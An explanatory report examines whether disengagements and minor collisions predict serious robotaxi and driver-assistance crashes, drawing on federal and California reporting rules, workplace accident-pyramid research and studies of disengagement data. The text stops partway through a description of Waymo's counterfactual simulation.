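# Whether disengagements and minor collisions predict serious robotaxi and driver-assistance crashes

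## The question, the systems and the crash reports

Automated vehicles on public roads have frequent small mishaps, such as a test driver grabbing the wheel or a robotaxi scraping a parked car at walking pace. Deaths and serious injuries are far rarer. Companies and regulators count the small events partly because they hope these events predict the severe ones. That hope owes much to H. W. Heinrich, a safety engineer who claimed in 1931 that many harmless workplace accidents underlie each major injury.

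Suppose a company's robotaxis have had several hundred minor collisions over a few years and have killed nobody. A regulator can infer little about the chance of a death from the absence of deaths alone. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) through June 2026, but it still publishes no separate comparison of fatal crashes because the mileage is too small for a statistically significant one. Other fleets have driven much less. People therefore turn to the minor collisions, and what they can learn from them depends on what they mean by "predict".

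### Three senses of "predict"

Ranking is the claim that fleets with higher rates of small events are also more dangerous. Suppose Fleet A has 30 light contacts per million miles and Fleet B has 10. If the claim holds for light contacts, A also has the higher rate of serious injuries, and a city choosing between them should prefer B.

A trend describes one fleet over time. For example, Fleet A's contact rate might fall from 30 to 15 per million miles in a year, and its managers might conclude that serious crashes have also become rarer, perhaps by half.

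A precursor is an earlier, less harmful event that shares a cause with a severe one. A single event can be enough to identify that cause, without calculating a rate. One of Fleet B's cars creeps into the raised tail lift of a parked truck at 3 mph, and engineers find that the software ignores objects that overhang the road without touching it. At 40 mph, the same flaw would put a tail lift through the windshield. If that later happens, the 3 mph collision was a precursor.

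Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. Fleet A might have halved its contacts by fixing how its cars park, without changing its rate of high-speed crashes. Its higher contact rate might only reflect narrower streets. Fleet B has the better numbers, but it also has the tail-lift flaw. A manager therefore can't conclude from a correlation across companies that "our scrapes are down, so we are safer". A case in which one scrape foreshadowed a death also doesn't show that counting scrapes is useful, since hundreds of others may have foreshadowed nothing.

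### Who is driving

Both the rules and the data depend on how much of the driving the software does. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) currently collects crash reports under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which takes its categories from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 1, a car can steer or control its speed, but not both at once. At Level 2, it can do both, but the human driver must still pay full attention throughout. Tesla's Autopilot and supervised Full Self-Driving are Level 2 systems.

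From Level 3 up, the software does all the driving within set conditions, and NHTSA calls it an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system may prompt a human to take back control. A Level 4 system, the kind used in robotaxis, doesn't need a human ready to take over inside its permitted area. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere. A prototype counts as an ADS if its maker intends it to become one, even with an employee behind the wheel.

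People supervise, assist or drive these vehicles in several roles. A test driver sits at the controls of a vehicle under development and must watch the road, the vehicle and the software, and be able to take over immediately, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules. An in-car safety monitor rides in a car that drives itself, often in the front passenger seat, and can make the car stop but does not sit ready to steer it. A remote assistant, as described in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), gives the car information, advice or a revised goal when it meets a situation it cannot handle, while the software keeps driving. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time.

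A good test driver turns a would-be crash into a disengagement, which is a switch from automated to human control during testing. Two fleets running identical software could therefore record quite different small events if only one had test drivers.

### California's reports

California began collecting such records before the federal government did. Under its 2018 rules, companies with testing permits had to send the DMV a yearly summary of their automated miles, their disengagements and the reasons for disengaging. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* also required them to report, within 10 days, any collision that damaged property or hurt someone.

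The DMV abolished the disengagement reports in April 2026. Companies had argued that test drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons that don't indicate a failure, and the DMV agreed that the counts were not the most meaningful measure of safety. The companies had an interest in making that argument, though this does not make it wrong. The old definition of a disengagement was also unclear. The DMV now says it covered any deactivation, including precautionary ones, but the Assembly's paper quotes a narrower wording, limited to failures of the technology and moments when safety required a takeover.

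In place of disengagements, companies now report:

- system failures that led a test driver to take over;
- immobilizations, where a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it;
- hard braking during testing, which means losing at least 3 meters per second of speed while decelerating at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more;
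- miles driven.

Companies had 120 days to start, so these series are only months old and not yet much use for identifying trends. The DMV also aligned its collision reports with the federal ones. The DMV reports now cover companies running commercial services as well as those that are testing, but leave out some of the lightest contacts, which the federal rules exempt.

### The federal order

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order (SGO) in June 2021. It applies to companies that NHTSA names, currently 106, and covers crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact. The 30-second window ensures that the data include crashes in which the system handed control back just before impact. The current reporting thresholds, in force since June 16, 2025, differ by class of system.

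| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving (Levels 3–5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a vulnerable road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| None of these, but a vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, expected to exceed $1,000 | Report the following month | No report |
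| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, where the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | Report the following month | No report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle struck the automated one | No report | No report |

A vulnerable road user is anyone who is not riding in a vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist. The five-day and monthly reporting periods start when the company learns of the crash.

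The bottom row of the table is new. The previous version, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), required companies to report every ADS crash, regardless of damage. The 2025 amendment introduced the $1,000 test and, for driver assistance, stopped requiring reports of crashes that had counted as severe only because a vehicle was towed away. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a filing that justifies the paperwork to the White House budget office, describes the other changes. Companies now have five days, instead of one, to report a crash involving a death, a hospital case or a vulnerable road user. Only one company has to report each crash, unless another has materially different information. Companies have to update a report only when they have new information, and they no longer have to file a monthly form when they have nothing to report.

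Most of these changes are administrative, but they make trends in the data harder to study. Other drivers quite often bump robotaxis gently from behind, and many of these bumps dropped out of the federal data in June 2025 without any change in how the robotaxis drove. A count of reports rather than crashes would also have fallen because duplicate reports disappeared. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected to the new exemptions and complained that the amendment did little about companies that under-report. NHTSA took comments again in 2026 and left the order unchanged.

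Even after the cuts, minor crashes make up much of the record. NHTSA expects about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year, of which 2,615, or 48%, fall below the five-day thresholds. It expects 3,704 initial reports a year for driver assistance, all of which will involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a vulnerable road user. The two totals are not directly comparable, because only the ADS total includes minor crashes.

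### Why the lightest crashes are hard to compare

The number of crashes reported depends not only on the reporting thresholds but also on whether the company learns of a crash. A robotaxi company owns its cars, covers them in sensors and can review the recording of a collision that only scuffs a bumper. Driver-assistance cars mostly belong to private owners. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it, and that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it knows of more. A ranking of driver-assistance makers by number of reports therefore partly reflects how much crash data their cars transmit.

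The order also doesn't require companies to report fleet size or miles driven. From the federal data alone, then, researchers can't calculate crash rates or use them to rank fleets. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, which is one reason so much of the research is about Waymo.

For human drivers the usual source is police reports, and researchers use these to build a benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers in the same area. Police hear of only some crashes. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. (Elsewhere the same page gives the first figure as 69.7%, so "well over half" is the safer reading.)

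If 60% of property-damage crashes by human drivers go unreported, the police know of only 40 in every 100. A robotaxi fleet that crashed equally often over the same distance and reported every crash would show 100, making it look two and a half times as dangerous. For injury crashes, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.5, and Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for injuries accordingly. It does not adjust its benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Nobody has an estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported, though the share is presumably much smaller than for scrapes.

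Crash rates can also differ because some count crashes and others count the vehicles involved. In 2022 US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which comes to 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the 3.3 figure. Using 1.9 instead makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

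Insurance claims also provide crash data, recording crashes for which someone sought compensation. They include some damage that is never reported to police, but miss damage that drivers settle in cash or ignore. The reinsurer Swiss Re has worked with Waymo on comparisons using claims. Claims measure moderate damage more consistently than police reports do, but they leave out minor contacts that a robotaxi company must report even though nobody lost money.

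### Measuring severity

To study whether minor crashes predict serious ones, researchers need a way to grade severity. American police use an injury scale called KABCO, in which K means killed, A a suspected serious injury, B a suspected minor injury, C a possible injury and O no apparent injury. An officer, not a doctor, usually picks the letter, so the middle grades are imprecise. "Serious injury or worse" in Waymo's figures means K or A. Companies filing under the SGO use different labels, from "minor" to "fatality", so Waymo requests the police report for each crash it has filed as serious or fatal before counting it in that category.

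Recording airbag deployment requires less judgment because an airbag either fires or doesn't. Waymo's airbags fire even when the car is empty. Deployment is a good marker of a hard impact between vehicles but a poor marker of harm to pedestrians.

Delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during a collision, comes closest to a physical measure of how hard the people inside were shaken, and it is one of the best predictors of injury when vehicles collide. It depends on mass as well as speed. If two vehicles meet in line and do not bounce apart, conservation of momentum gives

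Δv₁ = v × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

where v is the closing speed, m₁ the mass of the vehicle in question and m₂ the mass of the other. A car that rolls at 4 mph into a stationary car of equal weight loses 2 mph, and the other car gains 2 mph.

Waymo estimates from its sensor data that the change in velocity (delta-V) was less than 1 mph for both vehicles in 41% of its SGO-reported crashes. The share ranges from 34% in Austin to 43% in San Francisco. There is no reliable comparable figure for human drivers, because hardly anyone records their collisions when the contact is that light.

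The 41% leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists because a collision that barely slows the car can change their velocity much more. By the formula, a 2,000-kilogram car that hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 25 mph slows by just under 1 mph, a scratch-level event for the car, but the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 24 mph.

Low delta-V can also be misleading in collisions between vehicles. Two cars that clip mirrors at 40 mph may have no higher a delta-V than two that touch while parking. Like injuries and airbag deployments, delta-V reflects the severity of the collision that happened, but the mirror clip could have been a much more severe crash if the cars had been a foot closer together.

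## The accident pyramid and how well it held up in workplaces

In his 1931 book, *Industrial Accident Prevention*, Heinrich used insurance and factory records to estimate that out of 330 accidents, 300 hurt nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle or pyramid with the major injury at the tip. Many concluded that working to prevent small accidents would also make big ones rarer.

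Heinrich's label "major" is misleading because it covered any injury that reached an insurer or the state compensation commissioner. A minor injury was a scratch or bruise that needed only first aid. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, the safety consultant Manuele (2011) points out that this puts almost every injury needing more than first aid at the tip of the pyramid. So 1 in 330 was never an estimate of deaths, though people often cite it as one.

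Nobody can check Heinrich's 300-29-1 ratio, because the records behind it have not survived. Heinrich used the 75,000 accident files that writers often cite as its source to support a different claim, that unsafe acts by workers cause 88% of accidents. For the ratio, the first three editions of his book mention only an "absorbing study", and the fourth, published in 1959, gives the study's size as over 5,000 cases. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition, had only the earlier editions to work from. Manuele doubts that the database ever existed, because 5,000 cases in that ratio would include more than 4,500 accidents that hurt nobody, and firms rarely opened files on those.

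Heinrich also repeatedly changed which accidents the ratio described, without explaining why. In 1931, all 330 accidents had the same cause. In the second edition they were "of the same kind", and in the third they also involved the same person. The changes matter because a claim about accidents of one kind is much narrower than a claim about all accidents.

Lost data doesn't make the ratio false. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) cites a reply to Manuele by the safety writer Paul Difford, who argued that no evidence shows Heinrich was wrong. But later counts differ from Heinrich's and from one another, and nobody has found a universal ratio. In 1969 Frank Bird and George Germain reported 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 harmless incidents for each major injury. Fletcher, who studied 50 plants of one multinational in 1972, reported 19 minor injuries and 175 near misses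 or cases of damage for each major injury. In British figures published in 1994, construction had 56 lesser injuries and 3,569 no-injury events for each injury serious enough to report to the authorities, while the figures for oil production were 4 and 126.

### Three claims in one picture

The pyramid combines three claims, and people often offer evidence for one of them as if it supported the others:

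- severe events are rarer than minor ones;
- if an organization cuts its minor events, its severe events fall in proportion;
- minor and severe events have the same causes.

Serious accidents are rarer than minor ones almost everywhere. Jørgensen reports in *Prevention of "simple accidents at work" with major consequences* that European countries recorded 2.0 to 2.4 million workplace accidents a year in 2009–2010, with 90,000 permanent disabilities and 4,500 deaths. Waymo's crashes also become less frequent as severity rises. But this pattern alone is little evidence that preventing minor accidents would prevent serious ones. Paper cuts are far more common than lightning deaths, for example, but preventing them would not reduce deaths from lightning.

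The claim about proportion is a strong version of what the previous section called a trend, and the claim about causes is the one that matters for precursors. If all accidents had the same causes, removing a cause would prevent both minor and severe accidents, so the trend would more or less follow. But the trend could also appear without shared causes, because a diligent new manager might reduce sprains and deaths at the same time by separate means.

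### Do minor and severe injuries fall together?

Krause (2010) concluded in *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities* that the triangle was useful as a description of injuries but not as a prediction of them. Krause wrote for BST, a safety consultancy. Seven large companies, including ExxonMobil, Shell and Maersk, sponsored the study, and six of them supplied extensive injury data. However, the paper gives few figures, and BST was using the findings to design a prevention program for its clients, so public statistics deserve more weight.

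These figures also count against the idea that minor and serious accidents fall in proportion. Martin and Black, in *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, report that the US rate of nonfatal recordable injuries (roughly, those needing more than first aid) fell by 51% over 15 years, while the fatality rate fell by 25.5%. Over the last ten of those years, the rates fell by 34% and 12.5% respectively. Manuele reports a similar pattern in insurance claims between 1999 and 2003, when claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000.

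Still, deaths did fall, and some critics overstate the contrast with minor injuries. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* compares a drop in the rate of recordable cases, from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, with 5,190 deaths in 2016, an eight-year high. But the deaths figure is a count, not a rate, so it can rise simply because more people are working. Employers can also hide a sprain much more easily than a death, so part of the drop in minor injuries may reflect less reporting.

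Reporting may also explain why US states with low injury rates in construction tended to have high fatality rates, a finding Rebbitt cites from Mendeloff and Burns. Ranking the states' safety by reported injuries would therefore have been worse than ranking them at random.

### A test on 27,446 mines

The most informative test is *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), by Yorio and Moore of NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute. US mines must report certain dangerous events, such as roof falls, fires and explosions, even when nobody gets hurt, so their records cover the bottom of the pyramid unusually well. Yorio and Moore tested, across 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012, whether the number of lesser events at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. The data included 668 cases in which a mine had at least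 one death in a year.

The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1.10 means that each additional event is associated with 10% higher odds of a death the following year, and 1.00 means no relationship.

| Each additional event in the previous year | Odds ratio, taken alone | Odds ratio, allowing for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
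| Injury with medical treatment only | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

A mine with ten times the staff will have more injuries and more deaths simply because it is bigger, so the middle column's apparent support for Heinrich may reflect mine size. After Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and the other kinds of event, disabling injuries and no-injury events still predicted deaths, but ordinary injuries did not.

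Yorio and Moore offer an explanation, which they call speculative, for why the top and bottom of the pyramid hold up when the middle doesn't. About 75% of the no-injury events were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or the working face, and it is mostly luck when nobody is standing underneath and killed. Most sprained wrists, by contrast, come from accidents that could not have killed anyone.

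Some of the signal from no-injury events could just reflect the difference between underground mines and gravel pits, because the model doesn't control for the type of mine. Sand and gravel operations made up 46% of the sites and coal mines 20%, and roof falls happen only in underground mines. The model also doesn't separate lasting differences between mines from year-to-year changes at the same mine.

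Yorio and Moore found a clearer pyramid pattern when they regrouped the injuries by days of work lost. Adjusted for hours worked, the odds of a death the next year were 1.75 times as high at mines that lost 17 to 100 days in a year as at mines that lost none, and 2.69 times as high at mines that lost more than 100. Mines that lost 1 to 16 days were no different from those that lost none. However, they chose these cut-offs after trying several, which probably makes the pattern look clearer than it is.

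They found no fixed ratio either. They calculate that about 83 no-injury events carry the same weight as one disabling injury. But odds ratios multiply rather than add, so the correct figure is about 25, or about 16 in the adjusted model. They conclude that a mine that cuts its lesser events should expect fewer deaths, by some unknown proportion. Even that goes a little beyond the evidence, because they didn't test whether the lesser events and the deaths had common causes.

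### Sorting events by what they could have done

Krause and Martin and Black propose sorting events by potential rather than actual harm, a remedy that fits the roof falls well.

Reviewers go through all of a company's reported injuries and near misses and ask whether each situation, if repeated, could realistically kill or seriously injure someone. If so, the event has serious injury or fatality (SIF) potential, however little harm it did. In Martin and Black's example, one worker breaks a foot by stepping on a rock in the parking lot, and another breaks a foot when a forklift runs over it. The two cases look identical on a standard US injury log, but only the forklift case has much SIF potential. The company then tracks the SIF-potential events separately and looks for safety controls that were missing or ignored.

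Suppose a warehouse company has 100 injuries a year. Eighty are strains and cuts with no realistic chance of killing anyone. The other 20 involve forklifts or falls from height, and on average 1 in 20 of those is fatal. The company can afford only one safety program.

| Per year | Now | After gloves and lifting training | After forklift barriers and guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries without SIF potential | 80 | 40 | 80 |
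| Injuries with SIF potential | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Total injuries | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The gloves and training cut total injuries by 40% and prevent no deaths. The barriers and guardrails cut the total by only 10% but halve the deaths. A manager who judged the programs by total injuries would choose the wrong one. (The gloves may still be worth buying, since strains and cuts matter too.)

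Martin and Black used 1,028 case reports from seven multinationals, including a random sample of 571 recordable cases, to estimate the share with serious injury or fatality (SIF) potential. The average was 21%, but the share ranged from 10% to 36% across companies. Two companies with the same injury rate could therefore differ more than threefold in their rate of cases with SIF potential. Krause similarly estimated that about 80% of less serious injuries had low SIF potential, but the two papers probably describe the same project, so this isn't independent confirmation.

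They also compared the causes of 55 cases with SIF potential and 35 without. Breakdowns in life-saving rules, such as those for confined spaces or for isolating machinery, accounted for 42% of the cases with SIF potential and none of the others. Human factors unrelated to such rules accounted for 11% of the cases with SIF potential and 74% of those without. If these findings are right, Heinrich's claim about common causes fails for the pyramid as a whole but could still hold among events with SIF potential.

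This comparison has limits, though. The researchers judged SIF potential from the same case reports they searched for causes, and a fall from a scaffold counts as high-potential partly because it involves a scaffold. Their statistical model classified 78% of 457 cases correctly, but 319 of those cases had SIF potential, so guessing "high potential" every time would have been right 70% of the time. Neither paper reports the test a manager would most want to see, which is whether a company's rate of SIF-potential events predicted its later deaths.

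Whether minor and fatal accidents share causes also depends on how specifically people describe the causes. Manuele cites a study of 91,773 Pennsylvania cases from 1953, in which hazardous conditions contributed to 92% of nonfatal injuries and 94% of fatal ones, and unsafe acts contributed to 93% and 97%. Described this broadly, minor and fatal accidents have the same causes, but the finding is too general to help anyone decide what to fix.

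### Like with like

Most defenders of the pyramid don't defend the universal ratio. Rebbitt argues that each organization has its own pyramid, which it can build from its own history and use to spot departures from the normal pattern. Heinrich's later wording, about accidents "of the same kind", allows an even narrower version, in which near misses with forklifts should track deaths from forklifts but sprained wrists need not track either. Manuele calls the pyramid a myth but accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where there is a high-energy source, such as a powered vehicle or a live wire.

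Dutch accident records show why the restriction to one hazard matters. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, found that falling objects, other than those from cranes, vehicles or handling work, caused the most deaths. Machines in operation caused the most permanent injuries, and ladders the most recoverable ones. A national pyramid combines these hazards, so safer ladders would reduce the injuries at its base without preventing the deaths from falling objects at its top.

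Bellamy, Manuel and Oh (2014), in *Investigated Serious Occupational Accidents in The Netherlands, 1998–2009*, sorted 23,030 accidents into 36 hazards. Between the first and last years, the annual number of victims fell by 21% and the number of deaths by 26%. These similar declines fit Heinrich's pyramid better than the American figures do, but every accident in the data had killed someone, injured them permanently or put them in hospital, so the data cover only the upper part of the pyramid. Nine hazards accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The number of people struck by moving vehicles showed no significant decline, so the national trend could have falsely reassured someone who worked around vehicles.

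Comparing only similar events has its own problems. Manuele points out that a worker who falls from the tenth floor doesn't have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping injury, so each hazard needs its own ratio. Narrow categories also contain few deaths, which makes any ratio hard to estimate. And if a ratio fails, a defender can always say that the events weren't alike, so researchers have to define the categories before they look at the severe outcomes.

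### What a driving fleet would need

Nearly every crash involves a powered vehicle, so driving meets Manuele's condition about energy better than most workplaces do. But driving involves many different hazards. A driver rolling into the back of a stopped robotaxi and a robotaxi turning across a motorcyclist's path are about as different as a ladder and a falling load. To learn anything about severe crashes from minor ones, a fleet operator would have to group the minor ones by who hit whom, how, and at what speed, and pick out those that could have been much worse. Injury and delta-V alone won't identify these, as the example of the mirrors clipped at 40 mph showed.

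The comparison would also need the right measure of exposure. The mines show how much of an apparent relationship can come from size alone. Dividing by total miles would correct for a fleet's size but not for the type of driving it does. A fleet that adds freeway driving might have fewer contacts per mile and more severe crashes, because freeways have less parking and higher speeds. The comparison has to be between similar miles, with test drivers either used in the same way or absent throughout.

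Reporting also has to stay constant, but crash reporting to the federal government changed in June 2025. The chance that a particular kind of small event becomes severe has to stay constant too. If an update makes the cars brake earlier, and some crashes that would have been serious become light contacts, the contact rate could rise while the fleet becomes safer.

Finally, researchers have to check the relationship against a large number of actual severe crashes. Yorio and Moore could not settle on a ratio even with 668 fatal mine-years. Finding a precursor, such as the 3 mph contact with the tail lift, does not require so many severe crashes.

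## Disengagements and whether they track crashes

California's disengagement reports do not meet most of these conditions. Companies tested on different streets, interpreted the reporting rule differently and had few serious crashes for the reports to predict. But as Claims Journal (2020) noted, the reports were the only standardized public measure of the technology in the United States, so journalists and campaigners used them to compare companies anyway.

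### How a takeover becomes a statistic

The software can start a disengagement by detecting a fault and handing control to the test driver. More often, the test driver starts it because the car is doing something wrong, looks as if it might, or is making the driver uneasy. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a US Department of Transportation study, found that drivers started 86% of the disengagements that companies reported in California for 2022 and 2023, some of them purely from caution. The number of disengagements therefore depends heavily on how cautious the drivers are.

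The company then decides whether to report the event. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a precautionary takeover counted only if safe operation required it. Suppose a test driver brakes for a wobbling cyclist, and the recording later shows that the software had begun to brake too. Two companies could disagree in good faith about whether safety required the takeover.

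Sinha, Vu and colleagues (2021), in *A Crash Injury Model Involving Autonomous Vehicle*, cite disengagement rates among California's testers between 2014 and 2018 that ranged from 2 per 10,000 miles to 3 per mile. The highest rate was 15,000 times the lowest, and it's hard to believe that the cars differed that much in how dangerous they were.

A few companies can also dominate the totals. Khan and colleagues cite figures showing that test vehicles in California had 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes between September 2014 and November 2018, or about 1,290 disengagements per crash. But two companies reported about 147,000 of those disengagements. Without those disengagements, the ratio drops to roughly 100 to 1. Anyone building an accident pyramid from these data would have to explain why its shape depends so much on two companies' reports.

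### Halving the rate without becoming safer

A hypothetical company tests the same software for two years, driving 100,000 miles each year. Its test drivers take control 12 times per 10,000 miles downtown and twice per 10,000 miles in the suburbs. In the second year, the company moves most of its testing to the suburbs.

| | Miles, year 1 | Disengagements, year 1 | Miles, year 2 | Disengagements, year 2 |
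|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 80,000 | 96 | 30,000 | 36 |
| Suburbs | 20,000 | 4 | 70,000 | 14 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 50 |

The company can truthfully say it has halved its disengagement rate even though its cars are no safer for downtown pedestrians than before.

New instructions to the drivers could have the same effect. Suppose 10 of the 100 takeovers in the first year prevented a collision and the other 90 were precautionary. The company then asks its drivers to give the software more time. Precautionary takeovers fall to 41, but the drivers react later and prevent 9 collisions instead of 10. The company reports 50 disengagements and has one more crash. It could also report 50 without changing anything on the road, by deciding that 50 of the precautionary takeovers were routine and didn't need to be reported.

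The disengagement rate can also get worse while a company makes progress. Waymo drove 29,945 miles per disengagement in the 2020 reporting year, according to Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. The figure for 2025 was 19,234, according to *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. Miles per disengagement fell by more than a third over a period in which Waymo greatly expanded its driverless service.

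A likely reason is that companies had to report disengagements during testing but not during commercial deployment. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* puts the reported test mileage of all companies at 9.1 million in 2023 and 4.5 million in 2024, and attributes the fall to Waymo moving from testing to deployment. The miles Waymo still reported were presumably the ones where it was trying something new.

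Consumer Watchdog used the 2025 reports to argue that Nuro, which drove only 646 miles per disengagement, wasn't ready to carry passengers. That may be right, but on the same measure Zoox, with 60,682 miles, did three times as well as Waymo, and few people would conclude that Zoox was three times as safe. The DMV warned when it published the data, in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

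### Cruise in 2017

The filings for December 2016 to November 2017 show that disengagements do not always track crashes. *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* (Bigelow, 2018) compared disengagement and crash reports for Waymo and for Cruise, which was then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary.

| | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Automated miles | 131,676 | 352,545 |
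| Disengagements | 105 | 63 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,254 | 5,596 |
| Reported crashes | 21 | 4 |
| Automated miles per reported crash | 6,270 | 88,136 |

Cruise accounted for 26% of the state's automated miles and 21 of the 27 reported crashes. It disengaged about 4.5 times as often per mile as Waymo and crashed 14 times as often. The two companies ranked in the same order on both measures, but the gap in disengagement rates was much smaller than the gap in crash rates.

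This is weak support for ranking because it compares only two companies, which drove on different streets. More than 125,000 of Cruise's miles were in San Francisco, where heavy traffic could have raised both of its rates. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz had far higher disengagement rates, with 598 in 1,454 miles and 842 in 1,088 miles, and neither reported a crash. But at Cruise's crash rate, only 0.4 crashes would be expected in their combined miles, so the absence of crashes is weak evidence against ranking. Bosch also said it used its three cars to test edge cases on experimental systems, which would produce many takeovers whatever the quality of its other work.

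Cruise's trend over the year is more informative. It drove 395 miles per disengagement in the first three months and 5,224 in the last three, a thirteenfold improvement. Yet in September and October, two of those last three months, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements. Someone watching only disengagements would have thought the fleet had almost stopped having problems. Bigelow doesn't break the crashes down by month, so Cruise's crash rate may have improved as well.

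A fleet can crash more often than it disengages because some crashes give the test driver no reason to take over, such as when another driver runs into the back of a robotaxi at a red light. Sinha and colleagues examined 259 Californian crash reports from October 2014 to June 2020 and found that 62% were rear-end collisions and that the other party was at fault in 88%. California's reports also included crashes that happened while a person was driving the test vehicle, which made up 46% of the 259. Dividing all reported crashes by automated miles, as in the last row of the table, therefore probably makes the software look worse than it was.

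### What the academic studies found

In *Exploratory Investigation of Disengagements and Crashes in Autonomous Vehicles Under Mixed Traffic*, Khattak, Fontaine and Smith (2021) made the most direct attempt to analyze disengagements and crashes together. They sorted events from California's public-road tests into three outcomes: a disengagement with a crash, a disengagement without one, and a crash without a disengagement. They then fitted a nested logit model, which estimates how different factors change the probability of each outcome while allowing some outcomes to be more alike than others. They also fitted models that allowed for unmeasured factors that might influence both disengagements and crashes.

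Software failures and the behavior of other road users made a disengagement without a crash more likely. Vehicles also disengaged less often as the technology matured, by an estimated 8%. Khattak and colleagues conclude that disengagements help keep these vehicles safe, since handing control to a person can prevent a crash that the technology couldn't avoid alone.

That is plausible, and it means that a high disengagement rate can reflect careful supervision as well as bad software. But every event in the sample was a disengagement, a crash or both, with no uneventful miles for comparison. The model can therefore help explain why a disengagement did or didn't come with a crash, but it can't show whether fleets that disengage more per mile also crash more per mile.

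Sinha and colleagues looked at trends instead, plotting Google's (later Waymo's) cumulative disengagements from 2014 to 2019 against its cumulative miles, with separate curves for those initiated by the software and by the driver. The software curve flattened almost completely, while the driver curve kept rising, slightly faster than before. The simplest interpretation is that the software improved and the drivers stayed cautious.

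Sinha and colleagues point out that the same curves could appear with little improvement in the software. As test drivers gain experience, they learn which situations the software can't handle and take over before it hands back control. The company then records a driver disengagement where it would once have recorded a software disengagement. Which explanation is right depends on how many of the drivers' takeovers came just before the software would have handed over control. Sinha and colleagues think some but not all did, and the public data don't show how many. They also had to assume that Google's labels "failure detection" and "safe operation" referred to disengagements initiated by the software and by the driver, respectively.

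The more recent *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) covers about 39,000 disengagements over 14 million miles in California from 2019 to 2022. Test drivers started 77% of them, and 82% happened on ordinary streets. Kohanpour and colleagues used contingency tables to test whether categories occurred together more often than chance would produce, and found strong associations for the location and cause of a disengagement. However, the most common cause, at 39%, was "operator takeover", which describes what happened but doesn't explain why.

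The study's yearly totals work out to roughly 160 miles per disengagement in 2019, 870 in 2021 and 610 in 2022. These changes are hard to interpret because Toyota, Apple and Mercedes-Benz accounted for 61% of the disengagements and Waymo for under 3%, so the statewide rate can change a lot when one of the first three tests more or less. The study's mileage figures for individual companies can't be used to rank them, because they put Cruise at about 11,000 miles for the whole period, less than a tenth of what it drove in 2017 alone.

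None of these results shows whether a company's disengagement rate in one year predicts its crashes in the next, which is the kind of test Yorio and Moore ran on mines. California's test data could hardly support such a test for severe crashes, because only 35 of the 259 crashes that Sinha and colleagues studied injured anybody, and the crash reports don't consistently give the cause of a disengagement that preceded the crash.

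### Simulating what would have happened

A takeover in which the car would have stopped anyway counts the same as one that saved a cyclist. To tell them apart, engineers can simulate the next few seconds as if the driver had not intervened. Waymo described its version in Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. It worked like this:

1. The simulator starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. It runs the software version that was driving at the time on the recorded sensor data and calculates where the car would have gone.
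2. It checks whether that path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user. If it doesn't, there is no contact.
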